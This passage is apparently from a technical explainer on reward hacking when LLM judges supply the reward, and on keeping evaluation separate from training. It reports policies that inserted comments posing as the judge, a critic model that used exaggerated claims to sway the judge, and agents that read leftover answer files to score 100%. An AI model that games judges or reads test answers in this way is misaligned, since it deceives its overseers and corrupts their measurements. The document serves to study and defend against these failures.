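The 7 and 8 appear because the software calculates the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size. In the first ten steps, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one. When real solutions are rare, an answer that fools the judge is often the only one rewarded in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

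A rejected answer has a negative advantage, about −0.5 when q is 0.2 and −1.2 when q is 0.64. The judge in the earlier example accepted the claim of authority 61% of the time, so the claim's average advantage would be about +0.96 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones. Training discourages the claim on easy problems because ordinary attempts succeed slightly more often there.

In general, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the average answer in the group. Exposure doesn't account for this, which explains the one wrong prediction among the four repair runs. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all the policy's answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage and did not spread. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied each pattern's frequency by its expected advantage, the ranking score rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly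 because this measure ranks patterns on easy problems lower.

Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, would reduce the difference but not remove it. An accepted answer would have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and between 0.3 and 0.4 on easy ones. Removing the hard problems would take away the ones a policy has the most to learn from. It is also not clear how much of the effect comes from difficulty, because the two sets of problems drew on sources in different proportions. The gap in advantages remained when Lyu and colleagues looked at one source alone, but they did not train policies on a single source.

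### Timing, takeovers and damage

Exploitation began sooner when exposure was higher. In the main runs, the starting step was roughly 281 divided by the exposure, or about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and step 70 for an exposure of 4. This would make sense if the policy needed a roughly fixed number of rewards to learn a trick, and the exploited patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times when exploitation began. For the example with the two claims, the formula gave a rough prediction of step 82, with a likely range from 44 to 153. In all six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation started earlier than the formula predicted but within the likely range for each run.

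A formula fitted to one training set-up may not apply to another. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 runs on programming tasks with built-in loopholes and no LLM judge. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts used the loophole. A policy that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. The onset also depended on the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts and the learning rate, and it varied between repeated runs.

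Lyu and colleagues compared patterns competing within the same run, where the learning rate and prompts are the same for all patterns. Deng and colleagues compared runs that differed in these settings. To predict the onset, they built a simulator that tracks, for each prompt, how likely the policy is to solve the task, use the loophole or do something else. After fitting it to ten runs of a small model, they predicted the median onset step for a larger model with a relative error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model.

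A policy may switch from the first pattern it exploits to another. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern had taken over by step 300. It had low exposure before training, but the judge accepted it more often. Once a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches 61%. After that, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain, and only if the policy still produces it. Although the false-positive rate poorly predicts which pattern a policy exploits first, it better predicts which one the policy ends up exploiting.

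Exposure also doesn't measure how much damage a trick does. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained policies on arithmetic with an otherwise correct checker that they had altered to accept any answer containing a certain word. The rule was equally simple whichever word they chose, but the effects differed. When the word was a polite opening, the policy added it to mostly sound calculations, but when it was the name of a programming language, the policy began to write code followed by an invented result. *Checking the Checkers* gives the final accuracies as 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the programming language, compared with 85.6% for training with the unaltered checker.

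Egashira and colleagues also found that accuracy could collapse even when the checker's false-positive rate started very low. That rate is an average over the policy's current answers, so a trick the policy rarely uses hardly affects it. The rate rises as training makes the trick more common.

### CHERRL: adding a known bias to a judge

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, a rule could identify wrong answers because every problem had a known solution. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* deals with tasks that have no such solution. It introduces CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known bias to a judge's score:

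reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the chosen feature, otherwise 0)

Qwen3.5-27B produces the clean score by checking the answer against a rubric. Given different instructions, the same model also checks for the feature. Suppose one answer has a clean score of 0.8 and lacks the feature, while another has a clean score of 0.5 and contains it. Their rewards are 0.8 and 1.0, so training favours the worse answer. Researchers can see this happen because they record the clean score separately. In ordinary training, they would see only a single score that already includes the bias.

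The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering medical questions (HealthBench). They tried four features on each: particular words, a warm or polite tone, self-praise and a fixed structure. They dated the start of hacking to the step when the reward had moved away from the clean score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. That step depends somewhat on the thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations and reported the most frequent result.

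| Task | Feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Medical questions | Polite tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The *odds ratio* measures whether the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training. It is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a bad answer has it. If 20% of good answers and a third of bad ones praise themselves, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5.

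Within each set of tasks, hacking began earlier for features with a higher odds ratio. A feature that often accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them, whereas the low clean scores of bad answers work against a feature that mostly accompanies those. The odds ratio therefore adds information that exposure leaves out, since exposure treats a pattern as if it appeared alone.

The evidence for this is modest. With three features per task, the predicted order would occur by chance one time in six for a single task and one time in 36 for both. The ordering fails across tasks, since particular words had a higher odds ratio in the instruction task but the policy took longer to adopt them there. The ratios also vary with the number of steps included. The ratio for fixed structure was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60.

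Two of the eight combinations, polite tone in the instruction task and fixed structure in the medical task, produced no hacking. The researchers suggest that both features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover during the run, which fits the idea of exposure. Lack of ability cannot explain the polite tone result, because the policy used that tone 98.7% of the time when asked. It managed the fixed structure in only 66% of attempts, which may explain why this feature also spread slowly in the instruction task after hacking had begun.

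A larger bonus made hacking start sooner. When the bonus was for particular words in medical answers, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

### A general benchmark that missed the decline

The researchers also tested the finished policies on IFBench and Arena-Hard, neither of which supplied any reward. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and covers general requests. These are the results for the policies trained on the instruction task.

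| Policy | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without an added bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with a bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Trained with a bonus for fixed structure | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The policy that learned to praise itself became much worse at following instructions, yet it had the highest Arena-Hard score of the five. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have picked the worst policy. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences the policies had learned, much as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Alternatively, a general benchmark may measure instruction following only roughly.

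The problem sometimes showed up in Arena-Hard scores too. After training on medical questions with a bonus for self-praise, the policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench and 8.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 47.4 and 10.6 for the policy trained without a bias. With a bonus for particular words, the HealthBench score fell three points while the Arena-Hard score hardly changed.

Comparing answers from different stages of training revealed the change more reliably. An LLM agent given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the clean scores, detected hacking in all six runs and placed the start within 16 steps in five of them. In the run with fixed structure, where the change was gradual, it was 82 steps late. Monitors that judged 16 stages of training one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent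 would raise a false alarm.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Both main experiments used small policies, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and relied on something the researchers had planted. Lyu and colleagues planted patterns in the policy but used judges' real weaknesses. CHERRL gave the judge an artificial bias and planted nothing in the policy. Neither experiment shows how often a policy without planted patterns finds a real weakness in a judge.

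Policies sometimes find a judge's errors unaided, which is how Zhao and colleagues discovered the empty replies. *Checking the Checkers* describes another experiment in which five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. But in Lyu and colleagues' control runs, where nothing had been planted, the policy exploited no pattern in 300 steps.

Natural errors can also remain harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured how often software tests passed faulty programs on each task, then trained a policy on those tests. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the errors inflated the training reward, but they did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on separate tests did not fall. Sampling 16 programs per task beforehand was enough to predict where training would reward faulty code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of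 tests removed about half the problem.

The known patterns are becoming less useful as a test of new judges. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted one of the 14 patterns on 1.5% of problems and the others almost never. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the same year, accepted a single stray symbol on 84.7% of problems and hardly anything else. A judge that passes such a test may still have unlisted weaknesses, and a judge of essays can make errors that no test of fixed phrases would detect.

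Sampling the starting policy helps only with patterns that the policy already produces. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 answers for each estimate, about 5% of the number in a full run. If a pattern appears in none of them, its exposure is very probably below 0.19, a tenth of the lowest level at which a policy exploited anything in the main runs. That is reassuring for a run of 300 steps, but less so for longer ones. If the formula for timing held at such low values, which nobody has tested, a pattern with an exposure of 0.19 would take hold after about 1,550 steps. Long training runs, such as those of Liu and colleagues, come close to that many steps.

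## Designing a run whose evaluation stays separate

A test left out of the reward function can still influence training, because people look at its results during a run and change things in response. Two experiments from August 2026 tried to make a judge's reward harder to exploit without using the policy's evaluation measure. One varied which criteria earned reward, and the other gave the judge a critic.

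### Two judges every 20 steps

*Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science questions, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the current policy on prompts outside the training data. The medical policies answered 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, and the science policies answered 368 questions from ResearchQA. The science test is closer to the training data, because RubricHub's science questions also come from ResearchQA. The test and training rubrics shared no criteria.

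The researchers tracked four measures:

- Sonnet's score, their best available estimate of quality
- the gap between GPT-4o-mini's score and Sonnet's
- the *overclaim* share, meaning the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credits and Sonnet rejects
- the training reward on the full rubric, which shows whether a remedy has merely slowed training down

With the ordinary rubric reward, both judges' scores for the largest medical policy rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's score reached 31.2%. It then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

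If one judge were stricter by a constant amount, its curve would be lower but have the same shape, so that can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose. A judge whose strictness depends on the style of the answer could produce this pattern, as the researchers acknowledge. But the answers had also changed by late in training, when they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

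### Dropping criteria from the reward

The remedy drops a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step and calculates the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. All rollouts in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares their rewards with one another. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra judging and developers can log the full score.

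Dropout only rescales the average lead of one answer over another, but it makes some leads less steady than others. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because it meets one extra criterion with a weight of 4. In another group, an answer leads by 4 because it meets four extra criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, the average lead is 2 in both groups, but the first lead vanishes half the time and the second only one time in 16. Training therefore pushes less steadily towards a trick that earns one criterion than towards an answer that is better in several ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why dropout works and don't claim to have shown it. A trick that satisfies many criteria at once would survive dropout as easily as real quality does.

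The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

| Policy | Criteria dropped | Sonnet's score, medicine | Overclaim, medicine | Sonnet's score, science | Overclaim, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | none | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| | about 30% | 29.2 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| | about 50% | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |
| 4 billion | none | 23.2 | 47.1 | 41.6 | 46.7 |
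| | about 30% | 23.9 | 45.9 | 47.0 | 40.3 |
| | about 50% | 26.2 | 41.2 | 43.7 | 43.4 |
| 1.7 billion | none | 16.3 | 57.6 | 34.4 | 48.3 |
| | about 30% | 18.0 | 53.2 | 36.8 | 45.4 |
| | about 50% | 16.3 | 55.3 | 37.8 | 44.1 |

Sonnet scored the policy higher with dropout in 11 of the 12 comparisons and the same in the twelfth. Dropout never changed the training reward by more than 1.5 points, so it did not simply hold training back. It raised the peak score only slightly and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. The largest science policies still lost between 16 and 18 points, so a developer who uses dropout still needs the second judge to detect the decline.

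The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run that used 50% dropout, the average was 23.1, compared with 26.2 the first time and no better than the 23.2 without dropout.

The same variation affects the results for *block dropout*, which is meant for rubrics that state one requirement several times in different words. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, all three disappear only one time in eight. Block dropout groups similar criteria and removes each group as a unit. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two pairs of runs, and in the earlier pair block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

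The researchers also compared five dropout rates for the largest medical policy by their HealthBench-Hard results, and 50% performed best. Choosing a setting by its test result makes the test part of development, even though the test never supplied any reward.

### A critic that argues against the answer

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play two roles. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is another name for training on an AI model's judgments.) As "Alice", the policy solves a competition mathematics problem, and as "Bob", it writes a short critique arguing that Alice is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both texts and judges eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she gets a reward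 of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

In these runs, a program checked Alice's final answers against the correct ones to measure accuracy, but its results were not used in the reward. Without Bob, accuracy on validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the checker.

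The two-point gain is modest. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the lack of a decline, because a developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The answer checker is also a narrow measure, since it accepts flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, Alice did not learn to do this, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

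The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote at great length and won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Bob still used capital letters and claimed to have found catastrophic flaws. They accept that Bob may lie, because developers deploy only Alice's first answer. But they regard these surface-level tactics as apparent judge hacking and count them among the main problems future work should solve.

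Debate takes longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trains Alice's solutions. Kenton and colleagues also lowered the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, a single critique protected it much less. Letting Alice reply to Bob restored accuracy to nearly its level with the normal judge.

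In a side experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues found that a judge that compared two solutions was exploited faster than one that read a single solution, because the comparing judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. They did not test larger groups, but a judge that compares eight answers might have the same weakness.

For tasks without correct answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. The policy may fool that judge too, so the judge's scores should not be the only measure.

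### Three roles for the signals

Suppose a shop wants to train a customer support agent with a judge that ranks groups of eight rollouts. It can replay each of its 4,000 past cases with a simulated customer and a copy of the order system. Before training starts, the developers give every signal one of three roles. The *reward* updates the policy. *Validation* helps them decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. The *final test* estimates how good the chosen policy is, and they use it only once.

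| | Reward | Validation | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 3,100 cases from January to June | 300 other cases from the same months | 600 cases from July and August, some about new products |
| Criteria | General rubric: solves the problem, follows company policy, writes clearly | Right refund amount, right action in the order system, no false statement about company policy | Whether an experienced support worker would have sent the reply, and whether the account ends in the right state |
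| Judge | A Qwen model that ranks eight rollouts | A program for amounts and actions, a Gemini model for statements | People for 200 cases, a program and a Claude model for all 600 |
| When consulted | Every step | Every 20 steps | Once, after the choice of checkpoint is final |
| Who sees the results | The whole team | The training team sees pass rates but no transcripts | One person outside the training team, who then reports them |

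The dates matter because cases from the same weeks often concern the same faulty product or promotion. If such cases appear in both training and the final test, the agent may know the answer from training. The final test should also use a different model to play the customer, because the agent can learn what satisfies the particular model it trained with. Rubric dropout and a critic like Bob would both belong in the reward column, and the validation judge should not read the critic's arguments.

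The 200 cases that people graded can correct the Claude model's verdicts on all 600. Suppose Claude accepts 78% of the 600 replies. On the 200 cases, people approve 85% of the replies Claude accepted and 15% of those it rejected. The estimated share of good replies is then 0.78 × 0.85 + 0.22 × 0.15, or about 70%. This works only if people grade replies from the trained policy.

### Different metrics with a shared bias

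The three columns use models from three companies, but this doesn't make their verdicts independent. Machine translation researchers face a similar problem when they use one automatic metric to develop a system and a related metric to evaluate it. They call this *metric interference*, and *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) is about how to reduce it.

A test metric that shares a bias with the training metric can overstate improvement. Suppose the training metric is the sum of three independent parts with equal variance: real quality, a bias shared with the test metric, and its own error. The test metric contains the same quality and bias, plus a different error. If a developer selects outputs that score 3 points higher on the training metric, each of its parts rises by 1 point on average. The test metric then rises by 2 points although quality rises by only 1, so the developer would be right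 that the system had improved but would overestimate the improvement by a factor of two. If further training raised only the shared bias, the test metric would keep rising without any improvement in quality.

Measurements of agreement suggest that judges from different companies can share many of their errors. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several language models whether a summary was supported by its source article. Their verdicts matched human labels between 70% and 74% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, whereas two judges with 72% accuracy and independent errors would agree only about 60% of the time. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, because the human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Even so, a developer who trained with one of these models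 and tested with the other would have much less independent evidence than one might expect from two companies' models.

Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, scoring generated text, but that researchers in the two fields ignore each other's results. Fewer than 10% of the citations in either field go to the other. Researchers can therefore miss better tools. On a set of hard English-to-Chinese translation comparisons, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters was right 86% of the time, while the better of two much larger language models was right 80% of the time.

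Citing Goodhart's law, Gehrmann recommends that the fields share methods and data practices but remain separate, and that neither kind of model replace the other. For the support agent, this means that developers can build the reward and the tests with the same techniques as long as they don't use the same instrument for both. This is also a reason to keep the program that checks refunds as a test, because a program is unlikely to share a language model's bias towards confident prose.

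### How test information reaches the reward

The evaluation signal leaks most directly when a line of code adds a logged metric to the reward, as in OpenPipe's example with `independent_reward`. If the developers add the refund check this way, it moves from the validation column to the reward column, and they need another check for validation.

Validation criteria can leak into the reward without any change to the code. Suppose the validation pass rate for statements about company policy is low, so a developer adds "never misstates the return deadline" to the Qwen judge's rubric. The change is sensible, but the agent now trains on part of the validation criteria, and a later rise in that pass rate partly reflects the agent learning what the judges look for.

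Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes how large such an effect can be. In his production systems for reviewing contracts and code, one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions, rather than training its weights, and keeps the version that scores best. In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanations with reference explanations and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser added a standard preamble full of those keywords, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had not become any better at finding defects.

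The evaluation signal can also leak into the reward through another model. If the Qwen judge learned to grade from the Gemini model's verdicts and reasoning, the two may make the same mistakes, as the training judge and gpt-oss-120b did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The developers should record which model produced each judge's training data, as far as the judge's makers disclose it.

Tuning a judge's prompt against reference scores also creates a leak, because the judge then looks more reliable on those examples than it is on new ones. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 directories of code until its scores matched the reference scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched 51.9% of the time. Since the full set includes the original 15, agreement on the other 39 must have been about 41%.

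Some of this drop may not be overfitting. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a language model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, and the judge may agree less with that model than with the engineers. The 51.9% also comes from the best of six versions that Wahi tested on the full set, so it may be slightly too high. A developer with 80 cases labelled by people could avoid both problems by tuning the support agent's validation judge on 40 of them and reporting its agreement on the other 40.

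An agent with tools can also find the test answers on its own. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents could open files left over from previous evaluations, which contained the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contracts, compared with 68.1% once he removed the files and the tools. Wahi caught this because one of the 47 cases was faulty, with an expected answer that no honest analysis would produce. He now adds such impossible cases on purpose. The support agent's final test could include a case in which the expected refund is a random amount that appears nowhere in the customer's account, so an agent that gives that amount has seen the answer.

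### Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints

Even if all training and evaluation files and prompts are kept separate, the developers still use validation results each time they choose a checkpoint. Suppose they validate 20 checkpoints, one every 20 steps of a 400-step run. Even if all 20 are equally good, their measured pass rates will differ by chance, so picking the highest favours the checkpoint with the luckiest result.

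The size of this effect depends on the standard error, the typical chance error of a measured pass rate:

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the true pass rate and n is the number of prompts. With 300 prompts and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points. The table shows how far the best checkpoint's measured pass rate will exceed its true pass rate, on average, if the checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent.

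| Checkpoints compared | In standard errors | With 300 prompts | With 1,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |

If the best of 20 checkpoints passes 55% of validation prompts, its true pass rate may be 50%, the same as all the others. Five runs with different settings and 20 checkpoints each give 100 candidates, and the best score is then likely to be about 7 points too high.

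In practice the errors are correlated, because all the checkpoints answer the same prompts and neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers. If the correlation is 0.75, the exaggeration halves, from 5.4 to 2.7 points. It also shrinks if one checkpoint really is much better than the rest, because it would probably win without luck.

Picking the highest-scoring of several equally good checkpoints still yields a good checkpoint, but reporting the score used to pick it would be a mistake, because the selection inflates that score. Grading the chosen checkpoint on the 600 final cases gives an estimate without this inflation.

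The counting argument of Dwork and colleagues shows how much a team gains by limiting what it sees of the evaluation. If the team learns only which of 20 fixed checkpoints did best, the risk of a misleading result grows at most twentyfold. The argument gives no guarantee if the team reads the failed transcripts and rewrites the reward to fix the failures.

Wahi's system follows this principle by keeping the same held-out cases throughout and releasing only their pass rate after each round, without details of the failures. In his largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. He considers this good evidence of real improvement, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and he notes that repeated runs of an unchanged system often differ by one. Hiding failure details protects the held-out set from overfitting,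 but it doesn't make a result from so few cases reliable.

### Keeping the policy's reasoning away from the judge

The policy's private reasoning can also reveal cheating. One of Wahi's agents, for example, wrote in its reasoning that it would copy the expected text from the answer file. But if a judge reads the reasoning and lowers the reward for such statements, the policy may learn to leave them out and cheat anyway.

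The Qwen judge should therefore see the conversation, the tool calls and their results, but not the reasoning. Likewise, in Kenton and colleagues' debates, neither the judge nor the opponent could see a player's hidden reasoning.

Such a rule is easy to break by accident. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, graders accidentally had access to the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning behind recent OpenAI models. OpenAI investigated whether this had made the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour, and Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. A check of what the graders received is therefore stronger evidence that reasoning was hidden from them than a company's stated intention to hide it.

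The support agent's developers can run a simple check of this kind by inserting a random string into the reasoning of a few rollouts and searching the judge's prompts for it. They should also test whether the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

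### When the test falls and the reward rises

With a group-ranking judge, the average training score can stay flat however the policy changes. To see whether the proxy reward is rising, the developers can have the Qwen judge rank the current policy's replies against the starting policy's on the same validation prompts. If the judge ranks the current policy's replies higher increasingly often while the validation pass rate falls, the proxy reward no longer tracks the pass rate.

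A single low result may be due to chance. Suppose two checkpoints answer the same 300 prompts, and 20% of the prompts change from pass to fail or the reverse. The standard error of the difference is √(0.2 / 300), or 2.6 points, so a fall of 5 points is about two standard errors. Late in training, the medical policy in *Rubric Dropout* averaged only 3 points below its peak, and a single comparison on 300 prompts would probably not detect a fall of that size. Two low results in a row, or another low result on a reserved set of prompts, would be more convincing.

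If the fall is real, the developers should stop the run, because further steps reinforce whatever the policy has learned. Next they need to rule out a broken test. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The evaluation software could not read the judge's replies and silently gave every item 3 out of 5, which was close to the human average. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the useless prompt. In another case, a bug had labelled some contract clauses as acceptable although reviewers had objected to them. The optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the agent's instructions to match the labels.

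If the test works, the developers should next read samples, starting with rollouts from the training prompts, particularly those the Qwen judge ranked first. They might find the fault sooner by reading validation transcripts, but they would then be fitting the repair to those cases, and a better result on them would be weaker evidence that the repair works.

Suppose the samples show that the agent lists several possible refund amounts in each reply, and that the judge treats this as thoroughness. The developers can add a rule to the training rubric that a reply must commit to one amount. They found the fault in training rollouts, so the program that checks refunds is still out of the reward and can help show whether the repair worked. They should restart from a checkpoint saved before the lists appeared, because a later one would often produce them, and the judge might accept a slightly different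 version.

Sometimes the judge can't recognise the fault even with a better rubric, for instance because it can't calculate a partial refund. The developers can then reasonably use the refund program in the reward, but they must replace it as a test. They could have people work out the refunds for new cases, including some with kinds of discount that the program doesn't cover. To compare the new run with earlier ones, they would also have to grade the old policies on the replacement test.

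The same applies to the final test. If the agent fails it and the team uses the result to plan another run, those 600 cases become validation data, and the next run needs a new final test. A support department can easily build one, since customers supply new cases every month.

### What separation costs

The 900 cases kept out of training are 22.5% of the shop's data. The policy would probably learn something from them, particularly from the kinds of case that occur only a few times. The loss is greater when the withheld signal is the best one available. In MacDermott's comparison of training and validation, a developer who withholds a good test may have to discard several failed models before one passes.

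Judging costs money too. A run of 400 steps with 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt produces 102,400 rollouts for the training judge. Validating 20 checkpoints on 300 prompts adds only 6,000. But if the validation judge's input price is 20 times the training judge's, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's was relative to GPT-4o-mini's in *Rubric Dropout*, and transcripts are equally long, validation would cost more than all the training rewards together. Validating every 100 steps instead would cost about a quarter as much as the training rewards and would also reduce the selection effect, but the developers would notice a decline later and have fewer checkpoints to return to. They could run the refund program every 20 steps, since it costs almost nothing, and the expensive judge every 100.

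Human grading takes less time than it may seem. At five minutes each, 200 replies take about 17 hours. Restricting access to results is harder for a small team, because the same person may write both the reward and the tests. A script that stores the final cases and returns only a pass rate provides some protection, although whoever wrote the tests will still remember them.

With very little data, a separate holdout may not be worthwhile. Wahi doesn't use one for sets of fewer than 20 cases, relying instead on mechanical checks and a review of each proposed change. A shop with only 60 past cases could train on simulated ones and keep all the real cases for testing. The standard error near a pass rate of 50% would still be 6.5 points, so the test could detect a large drop in the pass rate but not a modest improvement.
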